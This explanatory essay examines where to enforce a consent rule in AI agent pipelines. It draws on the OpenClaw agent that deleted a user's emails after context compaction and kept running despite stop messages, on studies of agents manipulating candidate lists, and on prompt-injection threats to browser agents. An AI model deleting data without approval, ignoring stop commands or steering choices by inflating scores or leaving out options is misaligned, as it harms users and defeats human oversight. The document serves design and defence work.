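# Enforcing a critical safety rule at several stages of an AI pipeline

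## The consent rule, the three stages and the idea of layered safety

Defence in depth means protecting against one harm with several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself let the harm through. Nuclear engineers, network administrators and hospitals all use it. The idea is also relevant to AI systems that generate possible actions, select one and submit it to a final check that can veto it. Designers of these systems have to decide at which stage or stages to enforce a rule that the system must never break. One such rule is the consent rule, which forbids any intervention without the consent of the person affected. An intervention here is any action by the system that changes something belonging to a person or affecting them.

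### An instruction that stood in one place

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's accounts. Clearing the inbox is the first service OpenClaw's website advertises (Ahmed, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, 2026). According to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

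The real inbox was far bigger, which mattered because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction* documentation, the full history stays on disk and only the model's input on the next turn changes. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept running commands until she reached the computer and killed the processes.

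It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, gives a figure of more than 200, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives it as "hundreds". The posts these articles quote contain no number, and the AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue was also not fully sure of the cause. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but thought she might have missed one.

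Experiments still make her explanation credible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an agent through a similar inbox cleanup 100 times, with nearly the same instruction. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but authorised no deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but deleted emails without approval afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in 2 of those 25 (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37 per cent). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. That is a large improvement, but an instruction in a model's context only makes obedience more likely and does not stop a command from running.

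Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose when a conversation is summarized. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined summaries from real coding sessions and found that instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, were dropped about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its goal by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. As Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out, Yue's rule existed only in the chat. The agent wrote it into a permanent memory file after the deletions.

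Where a rule is placed can matter more than how it is worded. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents the same policies through different channels and then compacted the conversation. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was in an ordinary user instruction, but did not rise when it was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software preserved.

### One action through the pipeline

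Suppose an email assistant has more structure than Yue's agent and works in three stages. A proposal stage generates candidate actions, a selection stage filters and ranks them and picks one, and a veto stage makes the last check before execution. The assistant's owner has 30,000 messages. She has asked it to free up storage and told it to change nothing without her approval. One of the candidates is "delete 400 old messages", which she has not approved.

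At the proposal stage the action is still rough, and the model may not yet have chosen which 400 messages to delete. It works from the owner's request, the conversation (or a summary of it) and the contents of the inbox, including text written by strangers. If it takes the consent rule into account, it can leave deletion off the list or replace it with a harmless candidate, which is to show the owner 400 messages and ask whether to delete them. Later stages then don't have to handle the deletion. But the proposal stage has no control over what happens to its list, and a vague candidate can become a different action by the time the assistant carries it out.

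The selection stage receives all the candidates together, which here are deletion, archiving and a request for approval. Archiving is subject to the consent rule too, since it also changes the owner's mailbox. The selection stage can choose the request instead, provided that it treats consent as a hard constraint, meaning a requirement that no amount of benefit can outweigh. A points penalty is not enough, because a sufficiently attractive action can outweigh a penalty of any size. Suppose the ranking gives deletion 9 points for the storage it frees and subtracts 5 because approval is missing. Deletion still has 4 points and beats a request for approval worth 3. To respect the constraint, the selection stage has to remove deletion before it compares any scores.

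At the veto stage, the action is a finished command with the identifiers of 400 particular messages. A check here can compare exactly what will happen with exactly what the owner allowed, if it has access to both. It can block the command but cannot replace it with a request for approval. After a block, the assistant either does nothing or makes another proposal. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with AI agents, lets the agent try again. The agent submits up to three commands, a validator can reject them and return feedback, and the agent has at most four attempts at each decision. This keeps the plant from stalling over one bad suggestion, but an imperfect validator may have to judge several versions of it.

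### What a check is and how it goes wrong

A check is any component, whether code, a model or a person, that judges whether an action breaks the rule. A rule layer is a check written as ordinary code, and it always gives the same result for the same input. For the email assistant, it might look up a consent record, which stores who agreed to what, for which target, until when, and whether they withdrew consent. If no entry covers these 400 messages, the code blocks the deletion. An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether a proposed action is allowed. It can work with loose language that is hard to test for in code, such as an owner's remark that "the old newsletters can go".

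Chen used code to check whether an agent had broken a rule, by searching its command for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company. Chen used language models to judge whether a summary still contained the rule, because that was a question about meaning. Pairs of judges agreed in 62 to 83 per cent of cases, and one judge labelled every summary as having lost the rule. The majority verdict still separated the sessions well. There were no violations in the 18 sessions judged to have kept the rule, and violations in 40 per cent of the 63 judged to have lost it. An LLM judge can therefore be good enough to reveal a pattern across many cases and still be unreliable on a single case, and the owner of an inbox needs the verdict on their own case to be right.

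A check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a violation that the check lets through, for example when the assistant deletes the 400 messages without the owner's agreement. A false alarm is a permitted action that the check blocks, for example when the owner approved the deletion a minute ago and the assistant still refuses to do it. A check that blocks everything has no misses, but it also blocks every permitted action, so nobody would keep it on for long.

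A check can also escalate an action, which means referring it to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. In the example, the assistant would send the owner the list and wait. Escalation suits the consent rule unusually well because the person who answers is the one whose consent the rule requires. However, people who receive too many of these requests start approving them without reading them.

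Attackers cause some misses through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in material it has to process, such as an email or a web page. For example, a stranger could send the owner an email claiming that she has already approved deleting everything older than a year, and a model that reads her inbox may treat the statement as hers.

### Where the idea of layers comes from

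The phrase "defence in depth" is military. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), begins with the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy could not break through at the front line. The engineers of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. A "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. The full phrase appeared at Hanford in 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

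Nuclear regulators later organised the idea into levels. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five: preventing abnormal operation, detecting and controlling it, containing accidents with dedicated safety systems, managing severe accidents, and protecting the public through an emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The report treats the independence of the levels as a key element, and warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. It adds that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one missing.

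Computer security adopted the term but uses it more loosely. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of official definitions, includes one from the US standards institute NIST that covers people, technology and operations. The definition from Oman requires only multiple layers that guard against the failure of a single component. Five identical filters in a row would arguably meet Oman's definition but fall well short of the nuclear model. Even in nuclear regulation, people have defined and applied the term inconsistently, according to a historical review by the NRC.

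The best-known picture of layered safety is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) shows that the model took about ten years to develop, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall. The picture is persuasive partly because anyone drawing it puts the holes in different places. Safeguards with nearly the same weaknesses are like slices cut side by side from one block, and stacking them does much less good.

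### Copies and different safeguards

If a designer places the same LLM judge before each of the email assistant's three stages, with the same prompt and the same conversation summary, the result is three copies of one check. If compaction has removed the owner's instruction from that summary, none of the copies has the rule to apply, and the system would repeat Yue's failure despite the extra checks. Multiplying the copies' miss rates would give the share of violations that gets past all of them only if their misses were independent.

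Different safeguards against the same harm work from different evidence or by different means. *OperAItor* offers a choice of validators: an LLM judge that reviews the information supplied to it, a validator that compares a structured record of the action with a trusted ledger, and a simulation that predicts how the chemical process would respond. For the email assistant, an LLM judge would differ in a similar way from code that reads a consent record stored outside the conversation, a cap of 20 deletions an hour, or a trash folder that keeps everything for 30 days.

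The trash folder shows that it is unclear which harm the layers are meant to prevent. The folder is an excellent safeguard against losing email, comparable to the nuclear levels that limit the damage once an accident has begun. But it comes too late if the harm is acting without the user's consent, because moving 400 messages into it already breaks the rule.

Whether two safeguards are copies or different is also a matter of degree. The same judge receives a vague idea at the proposal stage and an exact command at the veto stage, so it may catch a violation at the veto stage that it missed earlier. Much of the disagreement over where the consent rule belongs is about how much this helps.

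One view is that designers should check the rule at every stage, because each stage has different information and can intervene in different ways, and a later check can still catch a violation that an earlier one missed. Others prefer to put all the effort into making a single, complete check sound, and to run it just before execution, when the action is exact and nothing further can change it. Still others distrust repeated checks altogether, because the checks tend to miss the same cases and having many of them leads people to think the system is safer than it is.

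## The case for checking the rule at every stage

Supporters of enforcing the consent rule at all three stages want a different check at each stage, suited to the information and actions available there, because each stage misses violations that only another stage can catch.

### What each stage adds

A model that considers the rule from the start can make plans that comply with it. Suppose the email assistant's owner needs 2 gigabytes of space by this evening and is about to go into a long meeting. If the assistant considers the rule when it proposes actions, it asks her for approval before the meeting, then uses the time to work out which messages take up the most room. If it considers the rule only at the veto stage, it may build its whole plan on deleting messages, only to have the deletion blocked when she can no longer answer.

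The proposal check also leaves fewer violations for later checks to catch. Suppose the assistant would propose an unapproved change in 100 out of 1,000 requests, and the veto misses one violation in ten. With the veto alone, 10 violations get through. If the proposal check first removes 80 of the 100, only 20 reach the veto and 2 get through. This assumes that the veto misses the same share of the remaining 20 as of the original 100. Those 20 may be harder to catch, since they have already got past one check, in which case between 2 and 10 would get through.

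The benefit can be larger if the assistant can try again after a block, as the agent in *OperAItor* can. A proposer that ignores the rule may keep sending new versions of the same forbidden deletion. If the veto had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one of four versions got through would be 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). Real attempts would not be independent. A veto that catches one version may catch them all, but the feedback after each block may lead the proposer to a version the veto accepts.

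However, the proposal stage doesn't have the finished command. Suppose the owner has approved deleting a shop's old newsletters, and the model proposes exactly that. The assistant then searches for the messages by sender, and the search also returns 12 receipts that the shop sent from the same address. The command would now delete the receipts too, which the owner didn't approve. Only the veto stage can find them, because it has the identifiers of all the messages.

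The selection stage can remove forbidden candidates before ranking the rest, so that storage savings can't outweigh missing consent, and then choose the best permitted one. But consent can change between selection and execution. Suppose the owner approves the deletion at 9:00, the assistant selects and queues it at 9:01, and the owner withdraws her approval at 9:05. The selection was correct when the assistant made it, yet running the command at 9:10 would break the rule. Only a veto stage that reads the consent record at 9:10 will catch this.

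The veto stage can compare the exact action with the owner's current consent, but it has no information about options that never reached it. Suppose the assistant tells the owner that she can either delete 400 old messages or pay for more storage, without mentioning that deleting eight large videos would free just as much space. She chooses to delete the messages. The command matches her recorded consent, so the veto stage lets it through. But her consent is less informed than it appears, because the assistant decided which options she saw. To catch this, a check has to examine how the assistant put together the list of options.

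### Control over the list of options

Two papers from the Spanish bank Santander address this problem. The first, *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), defines selection power as the ability to shape which options exist, which of them people see, and how the system presents them. An agent can use this power without breaking any rule. If it leaves out a valid option that it rates poorly, the remaining options may all comply, and a filter at the end of the pipeline will pass them.

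The proposed remedy is to remove the agent's control over the list of candidates. A separate component, which has no goals and does not learn, generates more candidates than necessary and then freezes the list. The AI agent scores the candidates and writes reasons for and against each, but it cannot add or remove any. A fixed program then makes the selection. It removes candidates that break a hard constraint before it considers the scores. It then limits how far the scores can spread, keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on every criterion, makes sure that several categories are represented, drops weak candidates and draws from the rest by weighted lottery. Doing nothing is also an allowed outcome.

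The system also fixes the lottery's random number before scoring begins and reveals it only afterwards, so the agent cannot tailor its scores to the draw. A final component blocks any option that lacks reasons on both sides and shuffles the order in which people see the options.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. They ran five attacks in which the agent tries to steer the shortlist through its scores or its written reasons, then repeated them with individual safeguards switched off or tightened. With every safeguard on, 45 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 57 per cent without the rule on variety and to 49 per cent without the limit on the spread of scores. Revealing the random number early left the rate at 45 per cent. Two stricter settings stopped every attack, but only because they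 blocked all output.

The type of attack mattered more than most of the safeguards. Across all settings, inflating the scores of favoured candidates worked 83 per cent of the time, while attempts to influence the order of presentation never worked. Most combinations of attack and setting had only a few runs per task, so differences of a few percentage points may be noise. The design also succeeded only modestly by its own standard, which allows the agent to influence the outcome but not to dictate it.

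None of the five attacks involved leaving options out, although this is the threat that makes a check on the final action insufficient. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz considered a test unnecessary because the agent in their system cannot remove options from the list. This is a reasonable argument about the design, but we still don't know how often an agent that controlled the list would leave options out, or how much harm that would do.

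The second paper, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), turns the argument into a short proof with two conditions. The system must fix the set of candidates before the agent starts scoring, so that the agent cannot remove any later. It must also generate the candidates by a random process that does not depend on the agent's parameters, so that the agent cannot influence what goes into the set. The agent therefore controls only the ranking, and every candidate remains available to whoever reviews the result.

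The proof protects candidates that are already in the set but does not ensure that the right ones get in. In the paper's experiment, the set held three candidates and there were five possible decisions, so at least two decisions were always missing. Generating the candidates took three calls to a language model per case. The study used one model throughout, so it is doubtful that candidate generation was independent of the agent. For the email assistant, a designer could do better with a line of ordinary code that adds "ask the owner" to every candidate list.

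The experiment used 300 invented banking cases in each arm. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve each case, approve it with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. In one arm, the model had only a written policy to follow. In the other, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González added four mechanisms outside the model. Fixed rules decided clear-cut cases, a filter rejected thin reasoning, and the system locked in the candidates before scoring and hid the random number until afterwards.

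The main measure was the share of empty deferrals, in which the model postpones a decision without telling the human reviewer anything useful. It fell from 27 per cent to 7 per cent. The accuracy of the decisions also rose, from 0.43 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But the fixed rules account for most of the fall in empty deferrals, because they decided about a third of the cases and the scoring treated their standard-form deferrals as fully informative. About 41 per cent of the deferrals that the model wrote were still empty. The fall was also not statistically significant, because the model with only a written policy rarely deferred.

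De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González then switched off the mechanisms one at a time to find out what each contributed. They expected the agent's decisions to become more sensitive to presentation when it generated the candidates itself. To test this, they reordered the same facts, softened the language, and counted how often the decision changed. The share of decisions that changed fell slightly, from 26.0 to 23.7 per cent, while empty deferrals rose slightly, from 7.4 to 9.4 per cent. They conclude that each mechanism is necessary, but these results do not show that for the fixed list. Sensitivity to wording is also an odd measure of suppression, since a model could leave out the same option under both wordings.

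So the reason for protecting the list is still mainly logical. An agent that writes the list can leave items off it, and a check that receives only the chosen action cannot detect the omission. Neither paper measured how often such omissions happen.

### Chrome's browser agent

Google's Chrome is a widely used browser with a layered design. Its agent can click, type and move between websites on a user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) names prompt injection as the main new threat. Even an advertisement or a user review could contain instructions for the agent to make a payment or send private data elsewhere.

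When a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, a version of Google's Gemini model called the planner reads the shop's pages and decides what to do next. Google has trained the planner on known attacks and uses techniques that direct it to prefer the user's instructions over text on the page. Parker still treats the planner as inherently vulnerable, because its job requires reading text from strangers.

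The next layer limits the sites that the agent can use. In the full design, a gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task and sorts them into two lists, one of sites the agent can only read and one of sites where it can also click and type. The browser doesn't show the planner content from any other site, so an advertisement from an unrelated site never reaches it. The planner can suggest a new site, but only the gating function can add it, and that function doesn't read web content, so a page cannot directly influence the decision. Ordinary code also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, because an address can carry private information out of the browser.

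After the planner chooses an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the basket, a second Gemini model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so malicious text on the page cannot reach it directly. If the critic vetoes the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

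The last layer is the user. The agent has to ask before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which the browser recognises from a fixed list. It also asks before it signs in with a saved password. For purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to" pause for permission or let the user take the final step. Meanwhile, a separate classifier checks each page for prompt injection and can stop actions based on a page that it flags.

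Chrome fits the three-stage pipeline only roughly, since Parker describes no separate stage that ranks a list of candidates. The gating function narrows what the planner can propose, the critic can veto it, and the confirmations are a form of escalation. The case for checking at every stage depends on the layers using different evidence, and these layers do. A page that hijacks the planner cannot use the same text to manipulate the critic. The drawback, which Parker acknowledges, is that the critic has less context.

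The critic's test also differs from the consent rule, because an action can serve the user's goal without her approval. If the email assistant's owner asks for more storage, deleting 400 messages serves her goal, and a critic that checks only for this match could approve the deletion. She would then depend on a confirmation request, which requires the agent to recognise the deletion as consequential. Chrome therefore has several layers of protection against hijacking, but it may have only one against a well-meant action that the user never approved.

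At launch, Google simplified the limits on sites by tracking only the list of sites where the agent could act and leaving out the separate read-only list. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same critic, site limits and human approvals but did not mention a read-only list, so it is unclear whether Google has since added one. Google tests the layers with automated attacks and pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious vulnerabilities. Neither account gives a success rate for any layer. Chrome is good evidence that experienced security engineers consider layers worth building, but it does not show how much each one helps.

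### Advice to the model and enforcement outside it

The benefits of an early and a late check are easiest to tell apart in a system that applies the same rules twice. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes an open-source memory and safety system for AI agents. The system connects to OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's emails.

ElephantBroker judges actions with a series of checks, starting with those that need the least computation. It first classifies the action, for example as a payment or a change to records, and looks up how much freedom the agent has with actions of that kind. It then compares the action with fixed rules and with examples of forbidden actions, and searches a database for any approval. In some settings it also consults a language model. The strictest result always applies, so if changes to records require approval, passing the other checks does not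 remove that requirement.

The system first uses the results when it assembles the model's context, by writing the rules that apply into the system message. The model can still ignore these rules, but if it has the reason for a restriction, it can look for a permitted alternative. This is the main benefit of a rule at the proposal stage. The system uses the results again when the model tries to run a command. Software outside the model intercepts the command, and if the checks have blocked it or an approval is missing, the software stops it from running and sends the model an error message with the reason.

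Lupascu and Lupascu put the effectiveness of the advice alone at "approximately 95%", but this is their own figure and they report no experiment behind it. Their suite of more than 2,200 tests checks whether the software works as intended, for example whether a blocked command fails to run, but does not measure how often a model follows the advice. That rate would probably vary a good deal with the model and the task. Even a true 95 per cent would let through one violation in twenty, which is too many for a rule that the system must never break. Lupascu and Lupascu reach a similar conclusion about payments, deletions and software releases, so they added the outside enforcement.

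The two mechanisms are only partly independent, because both rely on the same series of checks. If those checks fail to detect that deleting 400 messages requires approval, the model receives no warning and the interceptor does not stop the command. The interceptor therefore protects against a model that disobeys a correct verdict, but does little against a wrong verdict. It also stores verdicts so that it can answer repeated requests in under 5 milliseconds. This could be dangerous for the consent rule, because if the owner withdraws her approval and the system does not clear the stored verdict, the deletion would still go ahead.

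*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict the effects of actions, recommends a stricter standard: safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all. ElephantBroker's interceptor has independent authority, since the model cannot overrule it, but it relies on the same judgement as the advice.

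The survey also argues that separate safeguards become a safety architecture only when a signal from one can change what another does. For example, an uncertain prediction should lead to a different plan, and an alarm should reach a component that can intervene in time. ElephantBroker connects its safeguards in this way by tightening its thresholds and turning on the language model check if three actions within five turns produce warnings. A single check before execution could also count warnings, but it would have no record of forbidden plans that the assistant considered and dropped.

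### Official recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards, describes defence in depth as a core principle of risk management. Its example is a system that combines a model trained for safety with input filters, output filters, and other monitors. An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, illustrates the idea with a Swiss cheese diagram. The 2026 edition also finds that developers have made safeguards harder to get around, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

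This advice supports using several kinds of safeguard, both in training a model and in using it. It does not establish that the same rule should be enforced at the proposal, selection and veto stages, since a designer could follow it with a well-trained model, one sound check before execution and good monitoring afterwards.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) find in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that industries that use layered safeguards tend to have damaging failures, complex systems and threats that are hard to predict. Layers make most sense in these conditions because designers cannot list every way a check might fail, and so cannot be confident that any one check is complete. The paper recommends several independent measures for the most important areas of AI safety. The email assistant is complex and faces unpredictable attacks, though how damaging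 a failure would be depends on whose messages the assistant deletes.

### A bomb with four safety mechanisms

Ee and colleagues introduce their argument with an accident in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), an explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

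One of the bombs went through most of the steps that lead to detonation. It had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, stayed in the safe position. A safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on the weapons, later concluded that this switch alone had prevented a catastrophe.

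The accident supports layering. If the designers had relied on only one of the three mechanisms that failed, nothing would have stopped the bomb. They could hardly have known in advance which of the four would matter, so they had good reason not to choose just one.

In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a detonation required four separate control mechanisms, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). But at Goldsboro the four mechanisms gave much less protection than four independent ones would have, because a single cause disabled two of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each mechanism fails once in 100 accidents. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million accidents. In an accident that has already disabled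 three, the chance that the last one also fails is one in 100.

The switch that held, the first bomb's last layer of protection, was not robust, and a slightly different crash might have defeated it too. In the second bomb, hitting the ground turned the same kind of switch to "armed". That bomb was not close to exploding, because the impact also damaged the switch's contacts and an essential battery had not started. Still, the National Security Archive notes that the switch had failed in other incidents.

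For the email assistant, compaction is comparable to the aircraft's break-up. It can disable every check that relies on the conversation summary, while code that reads a stored consent record still works. If an intruder added a false approval to that record, the code would accept it, but a model with access to the owner's original messages might notice that she never agreed. Neither check is safe against both events, so a designer worried about both has a reason to use them together.

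## The case for one complete check just before the action

A designer can put all the effort into one check instead of combining two flawed ones. The check would run on the finished command, cover every action, and be small enough for people to verify. Supporters don't mind if earlier stages also consider the consent rule, since that saves the assistant from making useless plans, but they don't rely on those stages for safety. Their main arguments come from computer engineering between the 1970s and the 1990s, long before language models could act on a user's inbox.

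### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that existing machines could not do this safely. Locks and clearances kept outsiders away, but the new danger was a legitimate user who wrote programs to take control of the operating system.

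The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is effectively a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write".

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof. The system must invoke it every time, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

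A Honeywell computer of the time, running the GCOS III operating system, failed to meet these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But for some essential functions, such as input and output, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that limit switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the check, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

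For the email assistant, a reference monitor would be a small program that has sole possession of the mailbox credentials. When the assistant wants to delete 400 messages, the program looks up those messages in the consent record and either passes the command on or refuses it. The assistant must have no other access to the mailbox. If it can also open a terminal and run a script with the owner's password, it can bypass the check. The assistant must also be unable to write to the consent record, or it could approve its own requests.

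In the mid-1970s, security engineers formulated two design principles that build on these requirements. The first, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority for every access to every object, including during startup, fault recovery and maintenance. A system that stores earlier verdicts to save time must update them whenever the authority changes. ElephantBroker's stored verdicts would break this principle if they stayed in effect after the owner's approval ended.

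The second, economy of mechanism, means keeping the design as small and simple as possible, because ordinary use rarely reveals a gap in a protection mechanism. If the assistant never tries to empty the trash folder, it could run for a year without anyone noticing that it can do so without approval. People have to find such gaps by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short.

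The check should also refuse by default and allow an action only if it finds a permission for it. If a programmer forgets a case, this design blocks something that the owner approved, and she soon complains. A check that allows by default and looks for prohibitions would instead let a violation through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Testing is a poor substitute for reading the code. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a rule of thumb that if engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, it has about a 50 per cent chance of running that long again without one. By the same reasoning, an LLM judge that has handled 10,000 deletions without a miss has roughly an even chance of handling another 10,000 without one. Engineers can be more confident than this about a short program because they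 can work out what it will do, which they cannot yet do for a language model.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding AI components with simpler ones that engineers fully understand, and keeping the parts that need the most assurance small. They want a hierarchy of such guards, so their argument supports making the last check small and simple, but not removing the others.

### Earlier checks as a way to save time

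Even if the last check is sound, earlier checks can be useful for another reason. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider how to copy a file between computers without damaging it. The file can be damaged on the first disk, in either computer's memory or in the network, and either computer can crash partway through.

Saltzer and colleagues prefer to check a file transfer at the end rather than guard every step separately. After the steps run, the receiving computer rereads its copy from disk and calculates a checksum, a number that almost certainly changes if the file does. If the number matches the checksum of the original, the transfer is complete. Otherwise, the program tries again.

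A more reliable network cannot replace this comparison, because faulty disks or memory can also corrupt the file. Once the comparison is in place, a better network only reduces the number of retries, though that can save a lot of time. If a network loses one packet of data in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives whole 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a file of 500 packets less than 1 per cent of the time. So some checking along the way is worthwhile, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

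Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at M.I.T., where programmers relied on the intermediate checks. A network there verified the data on every hop between gateways, the computers that connected its local networks. The programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once per million bytes. The errors damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

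On this argument, a consent check at the proposal stage saves the assistant some wasted planning but doesn't improve safety, because the veto would block an unapproved deletion anyway. The 12 receipts among the shop's newsletters fit this view well, since only the veto could find them.

But a checksum almost never misses a damaged file, and a consent check may be much less reliable. Earlier checks are merely a convenience when the final check misses almost nothing, but otherwise they can make the system safer by leaving fewer violations for the final check to catch.

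The two cases also differ in how easily a failure can be repaired. A computer can copy a damaged file again, but the assistant may not be able to restore a deleted message. The assistant's check therefore has to come before the action and be based on what the command will do, rather than on its result.

Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warn designers to identify the end points carefully (quoted in a UT Austin course handout, 2025). For the file, the end points are the two disks. For consent, they are the command and the owner herself. The consent record is only a copy of what she agreed to, so comparing the command with the record cannot reveal a mistake in the copy. A check that reached the owner would show her the 400 messages and ask for her consent.

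### Testing a condition only once

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, argues that repeated checks can make software worse. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992), he criticises defensive programming, in which every routine tests its inputs even if its caller has already done so. Each extra test adds code that can itself go wrong, which seems to call for further tests. The added code also makes the software more complex, and Meyer considers complexity the worst obstacle to reliability.

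Meyer would rather have the parties agree on who is responsible for each condition. For example, a courier promises to deliver within four hours, and the customer promises to hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, so the courier has no obligation to handle heavier ones. In software, the customer's promise corresponds to a precondition, which the caller must satisfy before using a routine. Meyer's rule is that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in a test inside the routine, "but never in both".

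In lecture slides, Gotshalks (2009) calls this the non-redundancy principle and says that breaking it makes programs larger, slower and more complex, and adds sources of error. According to *ET*, part of Eiffel's documentation, software can even become more reliable with fewer explicit checks.

Suppose the email assistant has separate consent code at each of its three stages, and the owner gains the ability to approve deletions by sender as well as message by message. A programmer updates the selection and veto stages but forgets the proposal stage. The assistant then never proposes some of the deletions the owner has approved, and the programmer can't tell why from the veto's log. A single check would have needed only one change. Still, this error doesn't let through any deletion the owner hasn't approved. As long as every check has to agree, a faulty extra check mostly just inconveniences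 the owner.

Meyer's rule supports having one check but gives no reason to put it last. Since the caller is responsible for a precondition, the routine that deletes messages could run without checking that the assistant had obtained consent. This makes sense for what Meyer calls "honest parties", whose behaviour their programmers have fixed, whereas Anderson had a hostile user in mind. A language model that reads strangers' emails is somewhere in between, because it may follow an instruction hidden in an email without being hostile itself.

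Meyer concedes that defensive programming may be the only reasonable approach where programmers have not spelled out each party's responsibilities. Software built around language models often leaves these responsibilities unstated.

### What programs enforce around a model

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source AI agents, including OpenClaw. It found 5,017 constraints on the model's inputs or outputs across 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply.

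They divided the constraints by strength. The weakest are requests in the prompt that nothing checks, like Yue's instruction to her agent. Code tests the stronger ones. The strongest remove the ability to break the rule, for example by giving the model no delete function.

Code tests 86 per cent of the constraints that apply before the call, and another 13 per cent hold because the ability to break them is missing. Code also tests 97 per cent of the constraints that apply after the call. In the prompt, however, 67 per cent of the constraints are only requests. Some can only be requests, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But across all the systems, 268 constraints that appear only in the prompt concern form and could be checked by code, such as the length of a list or a fixed set of permitted names.

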